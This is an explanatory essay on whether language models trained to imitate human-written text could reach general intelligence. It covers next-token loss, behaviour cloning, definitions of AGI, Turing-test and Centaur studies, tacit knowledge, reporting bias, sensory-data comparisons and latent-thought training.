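# Can imitating human-written text produce general intelligence?

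## What is imitation learning on text, and what would count as general intelligence?

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get most of their knowledge by predicting, trillions of times, what comes next in text that somebody wrote. This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce the choices recorded in examples of someone else's behaviour, in this case their writing. Researchers disagree about whether this training can produce general intelligence, the broad competence that lets the same person do the accounts, follow an argument and learn a new trade.

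### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text "She put the ice cream in the", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 0.5 to "freezer", 0.2 to "bowl" and 0.01 to "oven", and divide the rest among thousands of others. Training then penalizes the model by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer used. If the writer wrote "freezer", the loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. If the writer wrote "oven", it is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it is far larger for a confident wrong prediction than for an unsure one.

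Over a text of *T* tokens the losses add up:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t*, *x_{<t}* is everything before it, and *θ* stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of current training methods, gives the same objective with the sign flipped, as a likelihood to maximise.) After each batch of text, an algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the weights come to hold a fact, such as that freezers are cold, it is because the fact made some writer's next word easier to predict, not because anyone entered it directly.

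### Why this counts as behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. To teach a car to steer this way, an engineer records what a human driver saw and how the driver turned the wheel, then trains a network to predict the turn from the view. There is no reward for arriving safely. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper that applies the method to scheduling problems, uses a loss that, for *N* recorded examples, comes to

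$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

In example *i*, *s_i* is the situation, *a_i* is what the demonstrator did in it, and *π_θ(a_i | s_i)* is the probability the learner gives to that action. If *s_i* is the text so far and *a_i* is the next token, this is the language-modelling loss again, with an average in place of a sum. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes this correspondence explicit, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call next-token prediction a special case of behaviour cloning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Text is simpler than driving in one way, because the next situation is just the old text with one more token added.

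Language models also share a known weakness of imitation learning. The learner trains on situations the demonstrator got into, but in use it faces situations of its own making. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the verge soon faces views that no careful driver ever recorded, and a language model likewise has to continue its own sentences, mistakes included. Rohatgi and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, if the family of models under training contains one that matches the real source of the text, the gap between model and source shrinks as examples accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the text. If no model in the family fits exactly, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best available model can grow in proportion to length, and no loss that simply adds up token by token avoids this in the worst case. They give a finite network trained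 on the whole internet as an example of a poor fit. The length-independent guarantee therefore doesn't cover real models, though the worst-case bound doesn't predict how badly a particular one will drift.

### What a perfect imitator would learn

Suppose that, of all the writers who got as far as "She put the ice cream in the", 70% went on with "freezer" and 30% with "bowl". A model that gives "freezer" a probability of 0.99 pays almost nothing most of the time and 6.6 bits the rest, which averages about 2.0 bits. A model that says 0.7 and 0.3 averages about 0.88 bits, and no other pair of numbers does better. With enough data and capacity, then, the ideal learner ends up with the true frequencies, which are an average over everyone who might have been writing:

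$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{<t})\, P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each writer *w* has a probability distribution *P_w* over how a text continues, and the average weights each *P_w* by the probability that *w* wrote the text so far.

An ideal imitator averages over all writers, but the weight on each writer changes with the text so far, so its output need not be mediocre. After a page of competent organic chemistry, nearly all the weight is on people who can write such a page, and the imitator continues as they would, with their typical errors at their typical rates.

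Sampling temperature, *T*, is one of two settings that affect a trained model's output. In effect, each probability is raised to the power 1/*T*, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, writing "freezer" 70% of the time and "bowl" 30%. At 0.5, it writes "freezer" about 84% of the time and "bowl" about 16%. Close to zero, it writes "freezer" every time. Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights.

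The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Context windows have grown long. The third-party listing *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's flagship model of that name a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels. A user can put a manual into the window and get answers based on it. But this doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without the manual starts with the same model as before.

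None of this describes what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies to people who call language models "just next-token predictors", often meaning that they can't be thinking. The essay points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. According to one influential theory, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. The essay also cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The researchers found that Claude tracks positions along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare quantities, which is nothing like using a table of which token tends to follow which. This refutes a bad argument against language models but offers little support for them, because an objective can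 permit a rich internal picture of the world without guaranteeing one.

### From base model to assistant

A network that has only learned to predict text is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. Turning it into an assistant takes more training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages.

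The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of the conduct they want, such as instructions paired with good responses, and train the model to predict them. The examples are more carefully selected than in pre-training, but the loss is the same, so this is still imitation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes both pre-training and fine-tuning as imitation learning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models built mainly for programming, also calls their early post-training stages imitation learning. Those stages used roughly 60 billion tokens of mixed instruction data, then three passes over about 40 billion tokens centred on coding.

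In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model stops imitating and produces its own attempts. These are scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. RL for the Laguna models used only automatic checks. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn through RL to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

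All of this uses far fewer tokens than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of models with published training details, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in a middle stage, and 45 billion in everything afterwards, including RL. The 45 billion is less than one per cent of the pre-training total. Token counts are a poor measure of RL, though, because the model has to generate long attempts and learns only a little from each. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that developers now seemed to use more computing power on RL than on pre-training. He cited talk on Twitter as his source, so the claim deserves only modest weight.

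No leading system of 2026 is trained only to imitate people. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, with no video or audio. The text includes prompts and preference data for RL. Even the imitation part of training no longer relies only on human examples. Anthropic's summary and OpenAI's equivalent for Astra both include synthetic data, and other AI models wrote some of Anthropic's.

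### A working definition of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many conflicting definitions, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a good number of them. OpenAI's founding definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports from late 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI when its systems can generate $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not the other.

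*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions more usefully, by whether they concern what a system can *do* or what it can *learn to do*. OpenAI's definition concerns what a system can do. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning puzzles for AI, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. A model might handle every familiar office task because its training data covered them all, and then be stuck when a firm invents a new one. In the same 2025 interview, Sutskever describes the reverse, a superintelligence like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows rather little but can learn any job.

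*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure general intelligence. It requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides that into ten abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and worth 10% each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old by now, so the totals are little guide to current ones. The breakdown is more interesting, because both models scored zero on one of the ten abilities, storing new learning over the long term.

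For judging imitation, we can call a system generally intelligent if it can perform the range of cognitive tasks that people perform and can learn new ones. This definition leaves out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude it, because they want to measure a mind and not its motors and sensors. Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions that leave it out, and cite Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Both positions are reasonable, but a system trained on text would have to do very different things to satisfy each, so it helps to treat physical skill as a separate, stricter standard.

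Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more radically, that people are not general at all. They point out that humans are good at what evolution selected for and bad at, for instance, chess, where cheap software beats the world's best player. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less here because the standard is the range of human abilities, whatever it is called.

### Two claims

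"Imitating text can produce general intelligence" can mean two things. The text-alone claim is that imitation is enough by itself, so that if developers keep lowering the prediction loss on human writing, the resulting base model will meet the definition. The base claim is that imitation provides a sufficient base, on which further training can build the rest. Without a limit on that further training, the base claim is trivial, since even an untrained network would be a sufficient base. The version worth testing allows the kinds of further training that developers already use, above all RL, in amounts they could afford.

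People often confuse the two claims, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. When GPT-6 Astra solves a hard problem, that supports the base claim, but it is little evidence that text alone is enough, because Astra was also trained with RL. If a base model fails, that is evidence against the text-alone claim but may not weaken the base claim.

The claim that text alone is enough had its strongest support between 2020 and 2023. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, took this as support for a strong version of the idea, in which sophisticated behaviour appears when ever larger networks with a scalable architecture are trained on ever more data, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict everything.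 In the essay's account, random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, knowing the letter frequencies lowers it to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People manage about 0.7, and on this view a model learns the abilities that matter most, such as remembering that a character has died, in the last few tenths. In March 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly told Patel that a model has to understand the reality that produced the text to predict the next token well. He thought this might even allow a model to surpass the people it imitated.

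Gwern and Sutskever were both less sure than later retellings suggest. Gwern had long found the argument too much like a magic trick. Getting "he" and "she" right everywhere improves the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and learning from such a faint signal might take more text than exists. GPT-3 persuaded him that the practical obstacles were smaller than he had feared, but he said he didn't know what a further fall in loss would bring. Sutskever told Patel in the same 2023 conversation that "this exact paradigm" was quite likely not the final form of AGI. By November 2025 he was saying that pre-training data would run out and that models generalise far worse than people do. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

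If text alone is the way to general intelligence, the stock of human writing limits progress, and developers already use a large part of it. If text is only a base, progress depends on the supply of whatever the later training needs, such as tasks that a computer can mark. Which claim is right also affects how human-like future systems will be. An imitator's habits, including the bad ones, come from people and should look familiar. A system that got most of its ability from trial and error could reach the same results by methods that no person ever wrote down.

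## How much of human behaviour gets written down?

A model that imitates text can copy only behaviour that leaves some trace in text. Text records a lot of behaviour, from proofs and recipes to arguments on forums, but much less of what people do with their hands, and even less of what everybody already knows. How much these gaps matter depends partly on how much a model can do with the behaviour that is recorded, which researchers have tested in conversation and in psychology experiments.

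### Passing for a person

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to say which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed 1,023 games, each lasting at most five minutes.

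Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of games, which isn't significantly different from guessing. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention, and the interrogators picked it 23% of the time.

Both winning models had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. If an ideal imitator averages over everyone who might be writing, a prompt like this narrows the range of writers it imitates. The instruction to know little was a good choice because a model has read far more than any one person, and interrogators who judged a witness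 human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right.

Jones and Bergen's result is limited evidence of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or a cash incentive might change the outcome. The result also isn't clear evidence that imitating text alone is enough, because the models had been trained further as assistants.

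Jones and Bergen also had to program the pauses before the models' replies, because most text has no record of how long it took to write. Each pause lasted at least a second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character of the previous message, and a random amount to simulate thinking time.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a newer Turing test in Finnish. The researchers expected Finland's language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model passed by the standard they had registered in advance. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Thirty-six games is very few, though. The researchers' score, right verdicts minus wrong ones as a share of all games, was 0.03, and the spread they report implies a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right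 about twice as often as they were wrong.

### Predicting what people choose

Conversation is a forgiving test because a person could say many different things next. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test, which was to predict the choice a particular person made at a particular point in a psychology experiment. They collected 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote them all out as text. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs are unknown at first.

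Binz and colleagues then further trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on data from 90% of the participants. They used the ordinary cross-entropy loss but counted it only on the tokens that recorded a human choice, which makes this a nearly pure case of behaviour cloning. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

On the remaining 10% of participants, the resulting model, Centaur, had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed to explain behaviour in particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

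Without any training on this collection, Llama came very close to models that psychologists had built for the purpose. The averages may not cover quite the same experiments, since some experiments had no specialised model. Ordinary text evidently contains a fair amount of information about how people choose.

Centaur also handled some changes to the tasks. One of the training experiments used a story about spaceships, and a later study kept the task but changed the story to magic carpets. Centaur's loss on the new version was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama, 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.69 for a coin toss. On a familiar kind of task with a third option added, Centaur's loss was 0.42 and the specialised model's was 0.98. Centaur improved only slightly on Llama in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from the training data. Its loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92,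 which means that Centaur gave the person's actual response a probability of roughly 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

In all these tests, the model predicted a person's next choice from their real earlier ones. Running a model on its own choices is a harder test, because small errors can build up, as they do for a driving model trained by imitation. Binz and colleagues tried this in three types of task. In one, some people repeat choices that were rewarded and others plan ahead. Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of the two, where a poorer imitator might have produced only the average participant. In another, the task was to predict an opponent's choices in economic games. Centaur predicted human opponents with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%, and people had also been better at predicting human opponents.

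Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people think across every kind of task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as such a theory. Matching people's choices doesn't show that Centaur matches the mechanisms behind them, because two very different systems can make the same choices. Centaur is also limited as a simulation of an individual, because its only information about that person is what they did earlier in the same experiment.

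The fall in loss from 0.58 to 0.44 also gives a rough measure of how much human behaviour ordinary text leaves out. People don't normally post a list of which button they pressed on each of 300 trials, but a text model could learn from such lists once researchers wrote them down. Some of the improvement may come from the model getting used to the format.

### Skills that resist description

Those choices were easy to write down because each was a press of a button. Much of what people know is harder to record, because they use it but can't fully state it. This is usually called tacit knowledge, and philosophers were arguing about it long before language models existed.

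In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, for instance by picking the wrong one for the occasion. If consulting a rule well required consulting a second rule, consulting that one well would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. So at least some know-how can't consist in having the right propositions in mind. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that someone who knows how to swim does know a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, but grasps it in a practical manner. Even if they are right, a swimming manual leaves out that practical grasp.

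A model trained on text may have more than knowledge-that, because text contains performances of some skills as well as descriptions of others. Text describes swimming, but it includes millions of finished performances of writing, even if they leave out much of the thinking behind them. A model learns to write a letter of complaint from other letters of complaint, much as an apprentice learns from finished work, and needn't consult a rule about letters at any point. By Ryle's standard, that looks like know-how. The concern that a model has only knowledge-that applies only to skills that aren't performed in text.

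Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up his view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among thousands and can't say how. His best-known example is the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the physics of the turn is simple enough:

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\varphi}{v^2}$$

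Here *r* is the radius of the turn, *φ* the angle of lean, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same angle of lean gives a turn with four times the radius. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright. A language model can recite the formula and apply it correctly, but like a physicist who has never been on a bicycle, it doesn't gain the ability to ride by doing so.

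Polanyi's examples mix kinds of knowledge that text fails to convey for different reasons. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. People keep it secret, or don't realise that others lack it, or don't know which detail matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that published papers weren't enough. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge, because it depends on who talks to whom. People could in principle write all of it down, and the dataset of human choices used to train Centaur is an example of this.

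Other knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is tacit because of how human bodies work. Collins calls this knowledge somatic and sees no deep mystery in it, because engineers can build a machine that balances. People's written descriptions leave most of it out. Engineers could store the machine's sensor readings as digits in a text file and train a model on them, but those readings would be embodied data in a different format and have little to do with what people write.

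Collins thinks the third type, collective tacit knowledge, is the hardest for machines. Riding a bicycle takes balance, but riding it through traffic also takes a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which differs between cities and changes over time. This knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in it. Models can learn some of it from text, because a good part of social life now takes place in writing. A model can learn the manners of a forum as a newcomer does, by reading a great many posts, but it can't learn those of a building site that way.

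Collins himself supplied some evidence that people can learn more from talk than one might expect. After years of conversation with physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered technical questions in writing well enough that other physicists couldn't tell his answers from a real expert's, though he had never done the physics. He calls this interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to practise it. A text-trained model might achieve the same in carpentry or surgery.

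Jones and Bergen's results from two groups of participants suggest a limit to this fluency. The San Diego students were questioning fellow students, so they could ask about campus slang or where people went for lunch. Llama won 45% of its games against the students, compared with 65% against the Prolific volunteers. GPT-4.5 won 69% against the students and 76% against the volunteers. Jones and Bergen think shared local knowledge may explain the difference, although the students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student most of the time.

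### The obvious goes unsaid

A second gap is what anyone could put into words but few people do. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this reporting bias in 2013, while working on programs that gather common sense by counting statements in text. In a huge sample of the web, "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed". A program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would rank murder as more common than breathing.

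The explanation is that writers want to tell readers something new. The philosopher Paul Grice had described the rule behind this decades earlier: say as much as the conversation needs, and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so a sentence that mentions it is wasted unless the breathing is unusual. If *f(e)* is how often an event *e* happens, and *r(e)* is the chance that someone writes about it when it does, then

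$$P(e \text{ appears in text}) \propto f(e)\, r(e)$$

An event that is a million times rarer but a million times likelier to get a mention will look just as common.

A bigger model does not automatically solve this, because even a perfect imitator would reproduce the frequencies in its text and so mention murder as often as people do.

How often people mention something is different from how often it happens, but text also contains evidence of how often it happens. A physiology textbook, for example, gives the resting breathing rate. People's tendency to mention what is unusual is informative too. They mention that a guitarist is left-handed but rarely that one is right-handed, so counting mentions is misleading, but a careful reader can infer that right-handedness is normal. A model trained on both textbooks and gossip can predict them better if it distinguishes how often things happen from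 how often people mention them.

Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested this in their 2020 paper *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*. The models generalised well enough to give better estimates than raw counts for common actions that people seldom mention, but they also overestimated very rare actions, which made that part of the bias worse. Those models are several generations old, so the results are better evidence that both effects exist than of their size today. Reporting bias is probably a smaller obstacle to answering questions than to accurately describing an ordinary day, because people can ask for a fact directly.

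### Four years of looking

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for twelve years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that there isn't much text compared with what people take in through their senses. He gave one version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large model trains on about 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

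By 2026 his own figures no longer showed a gap. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris in which he estimated all the text on the internet and the child's visual data at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, so the headline is slightly stronger than his numbers support. His estimate for text had risen fivefold, and his estimate for the child had fallen tenfold. If he assumed the same number of waking hours as before, the new total implies about 1.7 megabytes per second from the eyes.

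That is close to a correction one reader had already suggested. In the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, the reader checked the 2024 figures and found an estimate of roughly 2 megabytes per second for the optic nerve, adding that the real information content was probably lower by orders of magnitude. Still, LeCun's first figure of 20 megabytes per second is not absurd as an upper limit, though his second may be closer to what the nerves usually carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply the nerve's million fibres by 50 spikes per second under strong stimulation and 2 bits per spike. That comes to 100 megabits per second for each eye, or 25 megabytes per second for both.

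Whether bytes are the right thing to count matters more than a tenfold uncertainty. One frame of vision is nearly the same as the last, so most of the data is repetition. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. Video compression gives a rough measure of the repetition. The New York Times (2024) gives 5 million bits per second for a high-definition stream, and 16,000 hours of that is about 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes. Text also compresses, but less. English carries about 1 bit per character, so at about four characters per token, LeCun's 10¹³ tokens compress to about 5 × 10¹² bytes. After compression, the child's visual data is still about seven times as large as the text.

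Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a different objection with LeCun in 2024, saying that language is already condensed because people extract what matters before they write. For example, "glass breaks when it falls on stone" sums up a great many video frames of falling glass. LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than anything language can express, and that people who build things or pick things up rely on mental models that have little to do with words. Each seems right about a different kind of knowledge. The sentence about glass can help someone decide where to put a vase, but it doesn't teach them the movements needed to catch a falling one.

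In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, AI researcher Andrew Ng accepts that most human experience isn't verbal but argues that the quantity of text partly makes up for this. He estimates that a child hears around 10 million words a year. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion, over ten thousand times what a four-year-old has heard. Blindness also poses a problem for any argument based on how much data the optic nerve carries, because children born blind receive almost none of that data and still grow up perfectly intelligent.

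Zheng and Meister reduce the child's total the most. They measure what people do with that input and find that it comes to about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, at 1 bit each. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder memorised one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. At 10 bits per second, a four-year-old's waking life comes to 72 megabytes, and a hundred years without sleep would come to less than 4 gigabytes.

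| What to count | Child of four | Text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes, LeCun in 2024 | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | child, about 50 times |
| Raw bytes, LeCun in 2026 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | about equal |
| Bytes after rough compression | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹² | child, about 7 times |
| Words heard or read (GPT-3) | 4 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ | text, about 12,500 times |
| Child at 10 bits per second, compressed text (bytes) | 7 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹² | text, about 70,000 times |

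The ratio ranges from fifty to one in the child's favour to seventy thousand to one against, so a byte count alone can't show that text is too small. The last row doesn't settle the matter in favour of text either, because it depends heavily on what the 10 bits measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. It counts hitting the right key, but not hitting it slightly harder or blinking.

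A child might also learn a great deal from its senses without ever being able to report it. Zheng and Meister doubt this, citing a famous experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. This rewired part of the visual cortex. Yet even if a kitten's brain absorbed the change completely, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural images also take few bits to describe, and that nobody has made a convincing case that people learn much more from their senses than they can report. The experiment illustrates how little an animal may retain from a large amount of sensory data. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge LeCun has in mind, such as how a full cup behaves when someone carries it upstairs, which takes more than one range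 of angles to describe.

The most damaging objection, raised by the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei in The New York Times, is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person standing and walking. Including them would make the rate far higher. Those signals belong to Collins's somatic knowledge, the part of human ability that written descriptions mostly miss. Because the figure of 10 bits per second excludes most bodily skill, it can't be used to argue that text covers such skill. It is a fairer guide to typing, memorising and playing games, where the outcome depends on a short series of distinct choices. Tasks like these make up much of general intelligence if the definition excludes physical skill, and for them the small amount of data in text looks like a poor reason to think text inadequate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that has to clear a dinner table,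 and LeCun's new company, AMI, is training models on video for systems like that.

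## Does finished text show how the work was done?

Mathematics can be done without a body, and nearly all its results end up in writing, but the writing leaves out most of the work. For example, anyone can check the line "8051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying, but finding the factors takes longer. Someone who divides 8051 by each prime number in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100, which makes it 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always factorises, so this equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A book that uses these factors will usually print only that line, without the failed divisions or the comparison with 8100.

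Published text consists mostly of the results of work and leaves out most of the search that led to them. A proof in a journal omits the approaches that failed, and an essay omits its drafts. Unlike a cyclist's tacit knowledge of how to balance, much of this process could be put into words, and some of it was written down and then thrown away.

A model that trains on the bare line has to predict "83" immediately after "8051 =". A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it has to find the factor within that amount, recall it or guess. If it can only narrow the smaller factor down to the 24 primes below 90, an even guess gives 83 a probability of 1/24, a loss of about 4.6 bits. Training then makes 83 a little more likely after 8051, which doesn't help with 4891, whose factors are 67 and 73. The difference-of-squares method works on 4891 too, since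 it is 70² − 3², and a model trained on the written-out method can apply it to both numbers, one small step at a time. Research proofs pose the same problem on a larger scale, because the model has to produce in one pass an argument that took its author days or years of false starts.

Some text does show how the work was done. Textbooks contain worked examples, and students post half-finished attempts on forums and ask where they went wrong. Base models are trained on a great deal of this text, so when later training improves a model's reasoning, it is hard to tell whether that training taught the model something new or drew out what it had already learned.

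### The missing thought as a hidden variable

Let *X* be a text and *Z* the thinking behind it, which the reader never sees. The probability of the text is then a sum over every train of thought that could have led to it:

$$P(X) = \sum_{Z} P(Z)\, P(X \mid Z)$$

This has the same form as the average over writers that an ideal imitator learns, with thoughts in place of writers.

Suppose only two thoughts are possible after "8051 =". With probability 0.1 the writer notices 8100, and then writes the right factors 95% of the time. Otherwise the writer guesses and is right one time in 24. The total probability of "83 × 97" is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1/24, or about 0.13. Ordinary training on the line alone is designed to raise this total, but the line doesn't show which thought led to the factors.

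One possible remedy is to have a model read finished text and fill in the thoughts behind it, since it is much easier to work out how somebody might have reached a known result than to reach it from nothing. In the same example, the chance that the writer noticed 8100 is 10% before we see the answer and 0.095/0.1325, or about 72%, once we see that the answer is right.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried this on 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics. They cut each page into chunks of about eight sentences. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each chunk along with the three before it, and had it write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind that chunk. This produced about 1.1 billion tokens of synthetic thoughts.

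They then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights that had not been specially trained in mathematics, on the pages and thoughts together. For each chunk, a coin flip decided whether the thought came before the text, which trained the model to generate a thought and then write, or after it, which trained the model to infer the thought from the text. Special markers showed the order and separated thoughts from text, and the loss was ordinary next-token prediction throughout.

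Every method in the comparison was limited to 8 billion training tokens. The scores are percentages on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
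| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

The abstract reports a rise from 5.7 to 25.4 on MATH, but the 5.7 comes from the weakest baseline, which trained on the same pages about 16 times. A better comparison is the baseline that trained on different pages instead of repeats, which Ruan and colleagues had expected to be an upper bound. The model trained with inferred thoughts still scored more than twice as high as that baseline, using a small fraction of the human-written text.

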